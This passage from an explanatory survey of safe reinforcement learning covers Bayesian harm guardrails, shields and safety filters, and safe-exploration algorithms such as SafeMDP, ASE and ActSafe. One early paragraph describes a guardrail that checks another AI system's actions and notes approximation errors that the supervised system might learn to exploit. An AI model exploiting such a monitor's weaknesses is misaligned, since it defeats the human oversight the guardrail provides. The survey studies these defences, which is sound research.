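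Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, it is sufficient to take the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and a learner that changes its behaviour as it learns usually violates the independence assumption.

In their experiment, a learner repeatedly chose among ten options whose rewards depended on a hidden list of ten binary digits. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. The prior treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, so a 95% chance of keeping the true list in the set would require α to be below about 0.00005. But when α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and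 rewards low. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent.

At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the risk over the posterior, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The guarantee therefore gave little practical benefit in the range where the learner could still get much done. Limiting the risk of each action also did not keep the total risk low. Even a guardrail with access to the true list allowed many deaths when the threshold was 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have about a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

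Keeping several hypotheses can also protect against faulty records. Suppose that under one hypothesis the data show when harm occurs, and under another they show only when someone records harm. As long as the recording works, the two hypotheses predict the same data, so more data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, both stay in the set. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

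*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using such a risk estimate as a guardrail to check the actions of another AI system. The guardrail would raise a warning if the probability of harm crossed a threshold or if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The posterior is usually impossible to calculate exactly, so the guardrail needs a good approximation. The 2024 paper leaves open how to correct for errors in the approximation, including errors that the supervised system might learn to exploit.

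*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It bounds the probability that training a predictor to approximate the posterior produces one that would cause harm even behind a guardrail. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase this share. If that share were one in a billion and training could raise it at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

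These figures are illustrative, since the paper measures neither. It argues that dangerous predictors are rare because causing serious harm would take coordinated errors across many questions. It also argues that training would not favour them, as long as it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The bound does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

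### When the prior is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that their guarantees depend on the prior. If the prior excludes the true environment, the posterior may become confident in something false. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability p or with probability 1 − p, where p is above 1/2. With p = 0.9, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. Once heads lead by three, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. Later, tails will lead by three and the odds will reverse. These reversals continue forever, so the posterior never converges.

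One reply in the same paper is that, with independent observations, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, meaning those that predict the data best overall. Such a hypothesis may be right about everyday events but badly underestimate the chance of a rare accident, so this reply does not restore the guarantee about harm. The paper also suggests using partial explanations, so that no single hypothesis has to describe the whole world correctly, but leaves this as an open problem.

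The guarantee weakens gradually as the prior weight on the true environment falls. With α = 0.0005, the true environment has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping out of the set if its prior weight is 1%. The bound rises to 50% if the weight is 0.1%. At a weight of 0.05% or less, the bound is at least 100%, so there is no guarantee.

M1 and M2 produce the same observations until the learner takes an irreversible action, so the posterior before that action is the same as the prior, however long the learner waits. A poor prior therefore remains decisive, whereas in many statistical problems it matters less as data accumulate. Data can correct the prior only if the environments differ in something that the learner can observe safely.

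Another response is to use a prior so broad that it is unlikely to exclude the true environment. Ebtekar and Cohen use a prior over all environments that a computer program can simulate, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions. Their learner also assigns some probability to rewards falling to −L, although real rewards are never below 0. If L is large enough, even a small probability of this outcome gives an unfamiliar action a low expected value, as in the earlier calculation with the trap. When the expected value falls to −1 or below, the learner hands control to a trusted policy.

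A low weight on the true environment is less costly in this design. The expected number of steps at which the learner hands over control for safety is at most

L/(1 − γ)·ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 100 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 69,000 steps if w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and about 139,000 if w is 2⁻²⁰⁰. Reducing an already tiny weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ therefore only doubles the limit.

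The broad prior also has drawbacks. To ensure that the learner does not cause a given kind of disaster before the trusted policy does, L may have to double with each additional bit needed to describe the disaster. The learner also avoids harmless novelties because it cannot tell them from dangerous ones. Nobody can compute its prior exactly. And a broad prior is not enough without the large imagined losses. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gives every computable environment some weight, yet it can keep a learner following a bad policy.

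The theorems in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues do not cover this problem. Their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and the paper acknowledges that a finite dataset may contain too little information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. Someone could also design the prior or select the data so that the posterior leads to harm, so the paper assumes that both serve only to describe the world. In the M1 and M2 example, a perfect predictor with this prior would report a 1% risk for action a even if M2 were the true environment.

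The objection is strongest when the prior is a guess, and weaker when the prior rests on records that others can check, as with the satellite survey of Mars. Suppose inspectors examine 299 chemical tanks chosen at random and find no swapped valves. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such tanks have them. This supports a weight of 99% on M1 for the next tank, if it comes from the same population. If a new supplier has changed the layout, the records may be very weak evidence about that tank.

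## Knowing which actions can lead to harm: shields and safety filters

A designer sometimes knows more about a tank than records of similar tanks show. For example, an engineer who has traced a chemical tank's pipes knows which valve releases the gas, even if nobody yet knows the most productive way to run the tank. The environments that remain possible then differ in their rewards, but the same actions are dangerous in all of them. Every safe action is therefore a common safe action, and the learner can explore freely among these actions.

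A shield, also called a safety filter, uses this knowledge to block or replace unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning and describes two places to put them. A shield in front of the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one behind the learner lets it choose any action and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

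### Computing a shield

The designer first works out how dangerous each state is for a learner that acts as safely as possible from there on. Let β(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. If s is itself unsafe, β(s) is 1. Otherwise,

β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·β(s′),

where the minimum is over the available actions a, the sum is over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. (In a state where the learner can wait forever, any value satisfies the equation. The correct β is the smallest solution, which is 0 there.) Rewards do not appear in the equation, so the designer doesn't need to know them.

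Suppose a robot has to get from a start to a goal without falling into a pit, and it may cross a ledge on the way. The goal and the pit are both absorbing, and only the pit is unsafe.

| State | Action | Possible results | Lowest risk after this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | climb | goal 92%, pit 8% | 8% |
| Start | shortcut | goal 50%, ledge 50% | 1% |
| Ledge | creep | goal 98%, pit 2% | 2% |
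| Ledge | run | goal 90%, pit 10% | 10% |

The lowest risk is 2% on the ledge and half that, 1%, at the start. In a larger MDP, a program can find such values by value iteration. It starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then applies the equation repeatedly. Here, the first round gives 2% for the ledge but still 0 for the start, because the start's update uses the ledge's initial value of 0. The second round gives the correct 1%. Stopping too early understates the risk, so a shield with a guarantee needs a method that also provides an upper bound.

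The simplest shield with a 5% limit would block every action with more than 5% in the last column. This rule is too strict in one way, because it forbids running on the ledge. A robot that takes the shortcut and always runs if it lands on the ledge falls with probability 0.5·10% = 5%, which is within the limit.

The rule can also be too lax. Suppose that in another MDP the robot can jump any number of times, or stay where it is at no risk. Each jump has a 4% chance of ending in the pit. The shield allows every jump, since the robot could always stop afterwards, but a robot that jumps 20 times has a 56% chance of ending in the pit.

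### A risk allowance

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves both problems by including in the state a "safety level", the risk that the learner may still take. It starts at p, the limit for the whole run. With each action, the learner also chooses a safety level for every state that might come next. The average of these levels, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed the current level. Each level must also be at least an upper bound on β for its state, because the learner could not guarantee a lower risk.

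In the example, the robot starts with a level of 5%. It can take the shortcut and assign 0% to the goal and 10% to the ledge, since these average 5%. It may then run if it reaches the ledge. The jumping robot has to assign 100% to the pit, which leaves at most (0.05 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 1%, if it survives. It can't then choose to jump again, because a second jump would need a level of 4%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and safety level reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p. The safety level does not rise on average, and it is 1 in every unsafe state, so the probability of reaching such a state can't exceed the initial level. The proof does not depend on what the learner has learned, so the guarantee holds from the first training episode, but it applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 1%,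 1,000 training episodes could include ten failures on average. If even one failure is unacceptable, p has to limit the probability of a failure over the whole of training.

A second theorem shows that if the designer knows β exactly, the best policy under the shield earns the highest reward possible for any policy that keeps the risk within p. If β is approximate, the reward approaches this optimum as the approximation improves, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p.

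Both theorems assume a finite MDP in which the designer knows every transition probability that matters for safety. These probabilities can cover much less than the whole environment. In the Pacman experiment, the shield needed a model of the player and the ghost but not the coins, and this model still had more than 100,000 states.

The researchers added the shield to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in six environments with risk limits between 0.1% and 5% per episode. In all six, the shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training. One environment was the bridge crossing that Mitta and colleagues used to test learners that had to estimate the slipping probabilities themselves. Ordinary PPO settled almost immediately on the direct route there, which was too risky. The shielded learner took much longer but found the way across the bridge. Two algorithms that limit expected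 cost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, seemed to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a good reward in every environment. In the bridge environments, neither converged within a million steps, even after the researchers relaxed the limit to 50%.

### Filters that allow no risk

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter requirement that the probability of failure is exactly zero. It starts from the largest set of safe states within which a learner can stay forever with certainty. In these states, an action counts as safe if every possible next state, however improbable, is also in the set. The extended version of the paper (2025) proves that, outside the set, every policy that depends only on the current state has some chance of eventual failure. In the robot example, the set contains only the goal because every route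 from the start carries some risk, so no zero-risk filter can help a robot at the start.

A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. Oh and colleagues call a filter that meets the second condition "sufficiently permissive". They treat the filter as part of the environment, which gives a "filtered MDP". In this MDP, an unsafe action has the same reward and the same next states as the safe action that replaces it. For example, with a filter in M1, actions a and b both lead to the good state.

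The main theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every episode starts inside the safe set, that the environment does not change over time, and that rewards are bounded. It has three parts:

- The learner never leaves the safe set during training, whichever algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges in the filtered MDP, if its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold there.
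- A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best safe policy when it runs through the same filter.

The third part holds because the learner can propose any action, but only safe actions get through the filter, all of them unchanged. The best result over all proposals is therefore the best result over all safe actions. This makes the equation for the optimal values the same in both problems, and since the equation has only one solution, the optimal values are also the same.

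The filter has to stay in place after training. In the filtered version of M1, proposing b earns as much as proposing a, so the learner has no reason to prefer a. Without the filter, the learner may go straight into the trap.

### Does safety cost performance?

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter neither hinders learning nor limits what the learner can achieve, when the learner is compared with the best safe policy. They call the opposite view, which researchers have often assumed, a "longstanding misconception". The safety requirement itself may still cause a large loss, but the filter does not add to it.

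Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' media-streaming task shows such a loss. Data leave a buffer with probability 0.7 per step. A fast action adds data with probability 0.9 and a slow one with probability 0.1, so the learner must choose the fast action about 75% of the time to keep pace, but the safety rule allows it in at most half of the steps. The shielded learner improved during training, but its average reward stayed negative, which means the buffer sometimes ran empty.

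A filter that blocks some safe actions can reduce the reward more. If the three-state example includes waiting, a filter that allows only waiting is perfectly safe but limits the reward to 0. The theorem also concerns only long-run performance. A filter may slow learning, as in the bridge crossing, or speed it up by preventing useless attempts.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to either drive to a goal past pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used a fallback policy that had learned to avoid collisions. The first filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could safely slow almost to a stop. The second used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe.

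In five runs of each task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations during 100,000 steps of the goal task and 150,000 of the circle task. The neural filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner had. Filtered learners matched or exceeded the unfiltered learner's final reward, and the simulation-based filter did significantly better on the circle task.

These results support the theorem, but the tasks favoured it. A collision ended the episode, so the unfiltered learner lost its future reward if it crashed and also had an incentive to drive safely. The fallback policy had also trained for two million steps beforehand, and the reported violations cover only the later training on the tasks.

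### Intervening on estimated risk

In 2021, Wagener and colleagues proposed SAILR, a method for designers who have only estimates of the risks. The designer needs to know which states are unsafe and to have a backup policy with a low risk of failure from the starting state. The designer also needs an estimate, for each action in each state, of the risk of taking that action and then following the backup policy. These risks are discounted, so later failures count for less. SAILR does not require the transition probabilities or the rewards.

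SAILR overrides an action if its estimated risk exceeds that of the backup policy in the same state by more than a threshold η. This difference in risk is called the advantage. Suppose η is 1 percentage point and the backup policy has a risk of 2%. SAILR allows an action with a risk of 2.5% but overrides one with a risk of 10%. If the backup policy is certain to fail, no action is any worse, so SAILR lets the learner try something else. A rule with a fixed limit on risk would keep switching to the backup policy even though it could not help.

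During training, the learning algorithm treats each override as ending the episode with a penalty of 1. The learner is therefore trained to avoid overrides, unlike in the filtered MDP, and can eventually act without the backup policy.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the risk during training is at most the estimated risk of the backup policy at the start plus

(σ + η)/(1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor and σ is the largest amount by which any estimate falls below the value implied by the estimates for the next step. With γ = 0.99, a σ of 0.001 can raise the risk by as much as ten percentage points, even if η is 0.

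The final policy may also earn less than the best policy if SAILR would have overridden the best policy. If P is the probability of such an override, the loss is at most 2P/(1 − γ), plus whatever the learning algorithm loses by not finding the optimum. With γ = 0.99 and P = 1%, the first term is 2, compared with a maximum reward of 100. If P is 0, the first term is 0, which agrees with the theorem about perfect filters.

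In tests on simulated robots, SAILR led to far fewer violations than methods that limit expected cost. One version for a running robot used a simple rule based on the predicted height of part of its body. This version had no violations during training, but its final policy was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule overrode every action in some states, so the learner could not avoid an override. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without the backup.

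### When the safety model is wrong

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) notes that the validity of a shield's calculations depends only on the model's quality. If the model assigns an action zero risk, the shield lets the learner repeat it without limit. If the true risk is 0.001 per step, the learner has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, as in the earlier chance-constraint example.

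A safety level does not prevent this, because the shield calculates it from the same model. In the robot example, suppose the real chance of falling while running on the ledge is 30% instead of 10%. The policy of taking the shortcut and running then has a risk of 15%, but the shield calculates a risk of 5% and allows it.

Learning can make such an error more harmful. Suppose the model marks two routes as safe, but the slightly faster one has an unknown danger. A robot that chooses at random takes the dangerous route half the time, while one that learns to maximise reward ends up taking it every time.

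If the requirement is zero risk, a filter needs to know only which transitions are possible. Mistaking a 10% risk for a 30% risk does not change which actions it blocks, but omitting a possible transition can lead it to allow a harmful action. The result of Akshay and colleagues suggests that no fixed number of samples can show that a transition is impossible unless the designer already knows a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities. Without that bound, the designer also needs other evidence, such as the laws of physics or the way the machine is built.

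If the requirement allows some risk, the designer also needs the transition probabilities, but can use ranges instead of exact values. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use earlier data to find a set of plausible transition probabilities for each action. Their shield allows exactly the policies that stay within the risk limit for every combination of probabilities in these sets. If the sets contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the safety guarantee also holds with 95% confidence. In their experiments, shields that used only the best estimate could violate the limit.

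The cost of this protection is extra caution. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for learning from fixed data, but notes that its shield may be more conservative than one with the true probabilities. The ranges can be wide. With 1,000 trials of an action, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate them, gives a 95% range of about 4.3 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing this to 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million trials. (The inequality is loose for rare events. If no failure occurs, the roughly 3,000 trials from the earlier calculation are enough.)

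A learner could narrow the ranges as it explores. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study this approach when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound of 30% and blocks the action. The learner then collects no more data about the action, so the shield may go on blocking it even if the true risk is 10%. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound of 10% and allows the action, which gives the learner data but may expose it to a 30% risk. This is a milder version of the problem with M1 and M2, since the learner can find out whether the action is acceptable only by trying it.

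### What the designer has to know

A shield requires the designer, rather than the learner, to know which actions are unsafe. In M1, a learner with a perfect filter never has to find out that b is fatal, because the designer had to know it before the first step. The impossibility result still applies if the designer cannot tell M1 from M2, since the designer would then have to guess which actions to block.

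The designer often has the easier task because they have access to plans, physical theory and tests on separate equipment. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can be reused for any number of tasks if the dynamics and the list of failures stay the same. The safety model may also be much smaller than a full model of the environment. In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, the parts that the shield had to analyse were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

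The required knowledge includes the list of failures. A shield that prevents a chemical tank from releasing gas will not stop the learner from overheating the tank unless the designer has also listed overheating as unsafe.

Building the safety model may also require taking risks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that violations may occur while the designer gathers the information needed to calculate β. They add that the designer could avoid these violations by using an exploratory policy already known to be safe.

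## Starting from a safe region and judging by similarity

A shield requires a designer who knows every dangerous action in advance. Designers often know much less. They may know only that a rover's landing site is flat and how sharply the slope of the ground can change from one metre to the next. Several algorithms use these two facts to guarantee safety. The learner starts in a small safe set, uses measurements to judge states it has not yet visited, and adds those that must be safe.

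### How a safe set grows

Suppose each state has a safety value, and a state is unsafe if its value is below 0. The learner doesn't know these values in advance, but it can measure the value of the state it is in. The designer assumes that the value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states (Lipschitz continuity).

Let L be 0.1, and suppose the learner measures a value of 0.5 at the start. In the worst case, the value falls by 0.1 per unit and reaches 0 at a distance of 5 units. The learner can therefore certify every state within 5 units as safe without visiting the others. If the measurement could be wrong by 0.2, the learner has to assume a value of 0.3 and can certify only the states within 3 units. It can then go to the edge of the certified region, measure again and perhaps certify more.

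After a single exact measurement, this rule certifies all the states that are safe in every environment still possible, and no others. In one of those environments, the value falls at the maximum allowed rate in all directions, so every state more than 5 units away is unsafe. The rule therefore finds common safe actions when there are too many possible environments to list.

A safe state is of little use if the learner cannot get to it safely, and it may be a dead end if every way out is dangerous. The algorithms therefore add a state only if the learner can reach it from the current safe set and return through certified states. (Moldovan and Abbeel also require a way back, but with a chosen probability under a belief.)

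The guarantee fails if L is too low. If the true rate is 0.2, the value may reach 0 after only 2.5 units, and a certified state 5 units away may have a value of −0.5. If L is too high, the learner stays safe but is restricted more than necessary. For example, a learner that assumes 0.2 when the true rate is 0.1 certifies only half the distance it could have.

### Unknown terrain, known movements

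An earlier method of this kind was designed for problems where a learner can try any option it has certified as safe, regardless of what it tried before. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended it to MDPs, where the learner also has to travel between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given where each action leads but not which states are safe. They call ensuring safety without any prior knowledge of the safety values "an impossible task", for example if the values can change abruptly.

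SafeMDP estimates the values with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby states tend to have similar values. After each measurement, the process gives every state an estimated value and a standard deviation. The learner forms an interval around each estimate and uses the lower end to certify nearby states as safe.

The learner uses the upper end of each state's interval to decide where to measure next. A state is worth visiting if a measurement at the upper end of its interval would certify at least one new state. Suppose the upper end is 0.6 and L is 0.1. Even the best result would certify only states within 6 units, so the state is not worth visiting if the nearest uncertified state is 8 units away. Among the states worth visiting, the learner chooses the one with the widest interval and takes the shortest safe path to it.

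Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, its safe set contains every state that a learner could certify step by step if it knew the safety function to within ε on its safe set. The proof requires a known L and a bound on how irregular the safety function is, measured by a norm that depends on the Gaussian process.

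The theorem requires very wide intervals. They extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, where

β = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ).

Here B is the bound on irregularity, t the number of measurements, and γ the most information that t measurements can provide. With t = 100 and δ = 0.05, √β exceeds 360 even if B is 0 and γ is 1. Turchetta and colleagues used β = 2 in their experiment, so √β was about 1.4 standard deviations. If the Gaussian process is correct, each value then has about an 8% chance of lying below its interval. They chose this setting to show that less cautious parameters could be safe in practice, so the experiment does not test the guarantee.

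The experiment simulated a rover on a map of Mars, in a 120 by 70 metre area with a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety limit was 25. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored whether the rover could return soon got stuck, and one that ignored the safety limit eventually attempted an unsafe move at the edge of the crater. A third version stayed safe but took measurements without considering whether they could enlarge the safe set, and it covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

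Gaussian processes are slow because computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement affects only the averages within a fixed distance λ, so the time per update does not grow with the amount of data. The paper's algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, also drops the bound on irregularity and keeps only the known L.

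The safety proof is short. Suppose all states in the current safe set are safe, and the learner uses one of them, s′, to certify a new state s. Let g be the true safety value, l the lower end of the interval and d the distance between the two states. Then

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L·d ≥ l(s′) − L·d ≥ 0.

The first step uses the assumption about L, the second holds if the interval contains the true value, and the third is the condition for certifying s. The new state is therefore safe, and the same argument applies to the larger set. Murali and colleagues prove that all the intervals are correct at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, so the whole run is safe with at least that probability.

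The simpler estimate averages over states up to λ away, so it may be wrong by L·λ however much data the learner collects. This error also weakens the guarantee about reward, which allows a loss of more than 2·L·λ/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor. With the experimental settings of L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is a loss of more than 16, compared with a maximum total of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

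In a simulated test on terrain data from roughly the same part of Mars, Murali and colleagues' algorithm took 0.79 seconds to explore and entered no unsafe states. An older algorithm based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one. They also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 states and the older one 674, but the first figure cannot be right because the 40 by 40 grid they describe has only 1,600 cells. They used the same L as in an artificial grid and report no check that it was valid for the Martian slopes.

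### Practising somewhere safe

These two algorithms are given the effects of their actions and have to find out which states are unsafe. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* presents an algorithm for the opposite case, *Analogous Safe-state Exploration* (ASE). ASE is given the immediately dangerous actions but not the effects of its other actions, which may be random. Similarly, a tightrope walker knows that hitting the ground is bad but not which movements lead to a fall.

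The walker can learn about the high rope by practising on one a few feet above the ground, if each movement has the same effect on both. The designer gives ASE such analogies. For any two state-action pairs, the designer specifies which next states correspond and an upper bound, Δ, on the total difference between their probabilities.

The learner can rule out a fall even when the analogy is imperfect. Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least τ = 0.1, and that Δ is at most τ/4, or 0.025. If a movement cannot cause a fall on the low rope, its probability of causing one on the high rope is at most 0.025. No possible transition is that rare, so a fall is impossible there too. The gap between 0.025 and 0.1 leaves room for errors in estimating the probabilities from practice. Like the certificates of Akshay and colleagues, this argument depends on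 knowing a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities.

ASE makes five assumptions:

- The learner starts in a known safe set, within which it can move freely.
- It can also move freely within the larger region of actions from which a safe return is certain.
- It can travel between states in a safe region reasonably quickly.
- It knows the lower bound τ.
- Whenever a further safe action exists at the edge of its safe set, some way back from that action consists of steps that each have a close analogue inside the set, unless they are already in it.

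The paper argues that any guarantee needs prior knowledge, which the first assumption provides. The last assumption, the most demanding, ensures that the learner can always enlarge its safe set when there is more to gain. The paper argues that this is necessary for finding a nearly optimal policy.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. It also takes a limited number of steps that are more than ε worse than the best policy within the returnable region. This limit is polynomial in the size of the problem but can be very large. With 100 states, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires at least 100 million samples of some state-action pairs, up to a constant factor. The paper does not present the bound as tight, and its experiments used less demanding settings.

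To avoid exploring everything, ASE first computes the route an optimistic learner would take. If that route is not yet certified, ASE tries only actions that could help certify it. The paper tested ASE in a grid with islands surrounded by danger and in a platform game where a bad jump could lead to an unavoidable fall. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each learner entered.

| Learner | Grid | Platform game |
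|---|---|---|
| MBIE, which explores through optimism | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy, which sometimes acts at random | 915 | 768 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

All four learners had the same analogies, so similarity alone did not make ASE safe. ASE was the only learner in the table that had to stay within its certified set. Versions of R-MAX and ε-greedy with the same restriction also entered no unsafe states, but they took far more suboptimal steps than ASE before settling on a good policy.

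The learner would lose this protection if the analogy were false. Suppose the designer has declared the two ropes identical, but only the high rope sways in the wind. More practice on the low rope would only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion about the high one.

### Safe sets of policies

Many robots have continuous states and actions as well as unknown dynamics, so a learner cannot list its safe states one by one. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) keeps a set of safe policies instead. The learner starts with at least one policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or a demonstration. For each candidate policy, it calculates the highest expected cost under any dynamics model that still fits the data.

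The learner can certify a new policy if it behaves similarly enough to one already in the set. Suppose the cost budget is 10 and a policy in the set has a pessimistic cost of 6. If the new policy's different actions can add at most 3 to the expected cost, its expected cost is at most 9, so it is also safe.

ActSafe first runs the safe policies expected to reveal most about the dynamics, which lowers the pessimistic costs and lets more policies into the set. It then tries to maximise reward. A learner that tried to maximise reward from the start might never certify the best policy, because the policies that provide the necessary data may earn little reward.

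As et al. prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy among those it could certify within a given number of expansions. The number of episodes required grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

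This is a weaker form of safety than SafeMDP provides, since a policy can stay within an expected budget and still do serious damage in some episodes. A budget of zero would not solve the problem, because the theory assumes Gaussian noise. Such noise can be arbitrarily large, so every policy has some chance of incurring a cost.

In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe incurred no costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the most likely model of the dynamics incurred costs, which shows that ActSafe's pessimism helped prevent them. After exploration, ActSafe earned less reward than the less cautious learners.

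As and colleagues also tested a version with neural networks on robots that navigated using camera images, which the original theorem does not cover. This version violated the constraints much less often than other methods, but still violated them sometimes. For the first 200,000 steps, the learner collected data without any safety requirement, because As and colleagues considered it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network.

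### Where the expansion stops

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how far a safe set can grow. Their learner knows which states are unsafe but doesn't know the deterministic dynamics. For each state-action pair, it keeps a list of the next states that are still possible. It then finds the largest safe zone it can stay in forever, whichever of those next states are the true ones.

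Once the learner has found this zone, all its data come from inside it. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone cannot grow unless these data also rule out some possible transitions outside it, which requires some form of continuity. This is why every method here needs an assumption about similarity as well as a safe place to start.

For example, suppose positions are whole numbers and a tested action leads to position 3. Suppose also that an untested state-action pair is at distance 1 from the tested one and the designer assumes L = 1.73. The two next states can differ by at most 1.73, so the untested action can lead only to positions 2, 3 or 4. If all three are in the zone, the learner can add the action.

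The learner alternates between exploring its zone and ruling out transitions until neither the zone nor the set of ruled-out transitions changes. Yang and colleagues call this end state the equilibrium of safe exploration. Finding every transition that can be ruled out is computationally hard, so their practical algorithm uses a simpler test that may miss some. The learner stays safe, but its zone may be smaller than necessary.

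The experiment tested the algorithm on a simple moving object with whole-number position and speed. The true L was 1.73, and the table shows how much of the largest possible safe zone the learner found with different assumed values of L.

| Assumed L | Share of the safe zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

The grid probably explains the sudden drop. In the earlier example, L = 1.90 would still leave only positions 2, 3 and 4, but L = 2.00 would also leave 1 and 5. A small increase in caution can therefore stop the expansion almost at once. The starting knowledge mattered just as much. The learner started out knowing the true dynamics in one region of states, and when Yang and colleagues cut that region's radius from 2 to 1, the share fell from 100% to 0.44%. In a pendulum task, the learner found only about 52% of the safe zone with the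 default settings.

Even with the correct L and perfect measurements, a learner may never reach some safe states. For example, suppose every state in a corridor has a safety value of 0.05 and neighbouring states are one unit apart. With L = 0.1, a learner in the first state can conclude only that the next state has a value of at least −0.05, so it never moves, even though the whole corridor is safe. Measuring the first state again will not help. If the learner could take steps of half a unit, it would know that the next value was at least 0 and could continue to the end.

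A learner cannot cross a wider gap this way. Suppose a rover is on a safe plain, and a ravine separates it from a safe plateau. Every route to the plateau passes through unsafe states, so the rover never gets there. Yang and colleagues note that to explore such a separate region, a learner would have to start again inside it. An engineer could carry the rover across, but would need to know a safe place to put it down.

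The performance guarantees therefore compare the learner with the best policy within the region, or among the policies, that it can certify as safe. If the best reward is 1 per step on the plain and 100 on the plateau, a rover that can certify only the plain counts as optimal when it earns 1 per step. ASE avoids part of this problem by assuming that suitable analogies always exist, but its comparison also leaves out places from which there is no safe return.

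### When the feedback is only "safe" or "unsafe"

Similarity helps much less if the learner receives a label instead of a number. In the first example, a measurement of 0.5 certified every state within 5 units. The label "safe" shows only that the value is at least 0. If it is exactly 0, states arbitrarily close by could have negative values. A safe label therefore certifies only the state itself, whether L is 0.1 or any other positive rate.

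The learner then needs a different assumption, such as a rule about which labels can occur together. Suppose the designer knows that a slope is safe if and only if it is below some unknown angle. If a 20-degree slope is labeled safe, all gentler slopes must be safe too. But the label does not show whether a 21-degree slope is safe, and driving on one to find out would be risky.

Labels are more useful if the learner can get them without acting, for example by sending photographs to an inspector. If a 20-degree slope is safe and a 40-degree slope is unsafe, the learner can ask about 30 degrees, then about 25 or 35, and so on. Five questions narrow the range to less than one degree. Some of the slopes it asks about will probably be unsafe, but that is harmless because the rover doesn't have to drive on them.

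### Checking the assumption without taking risks

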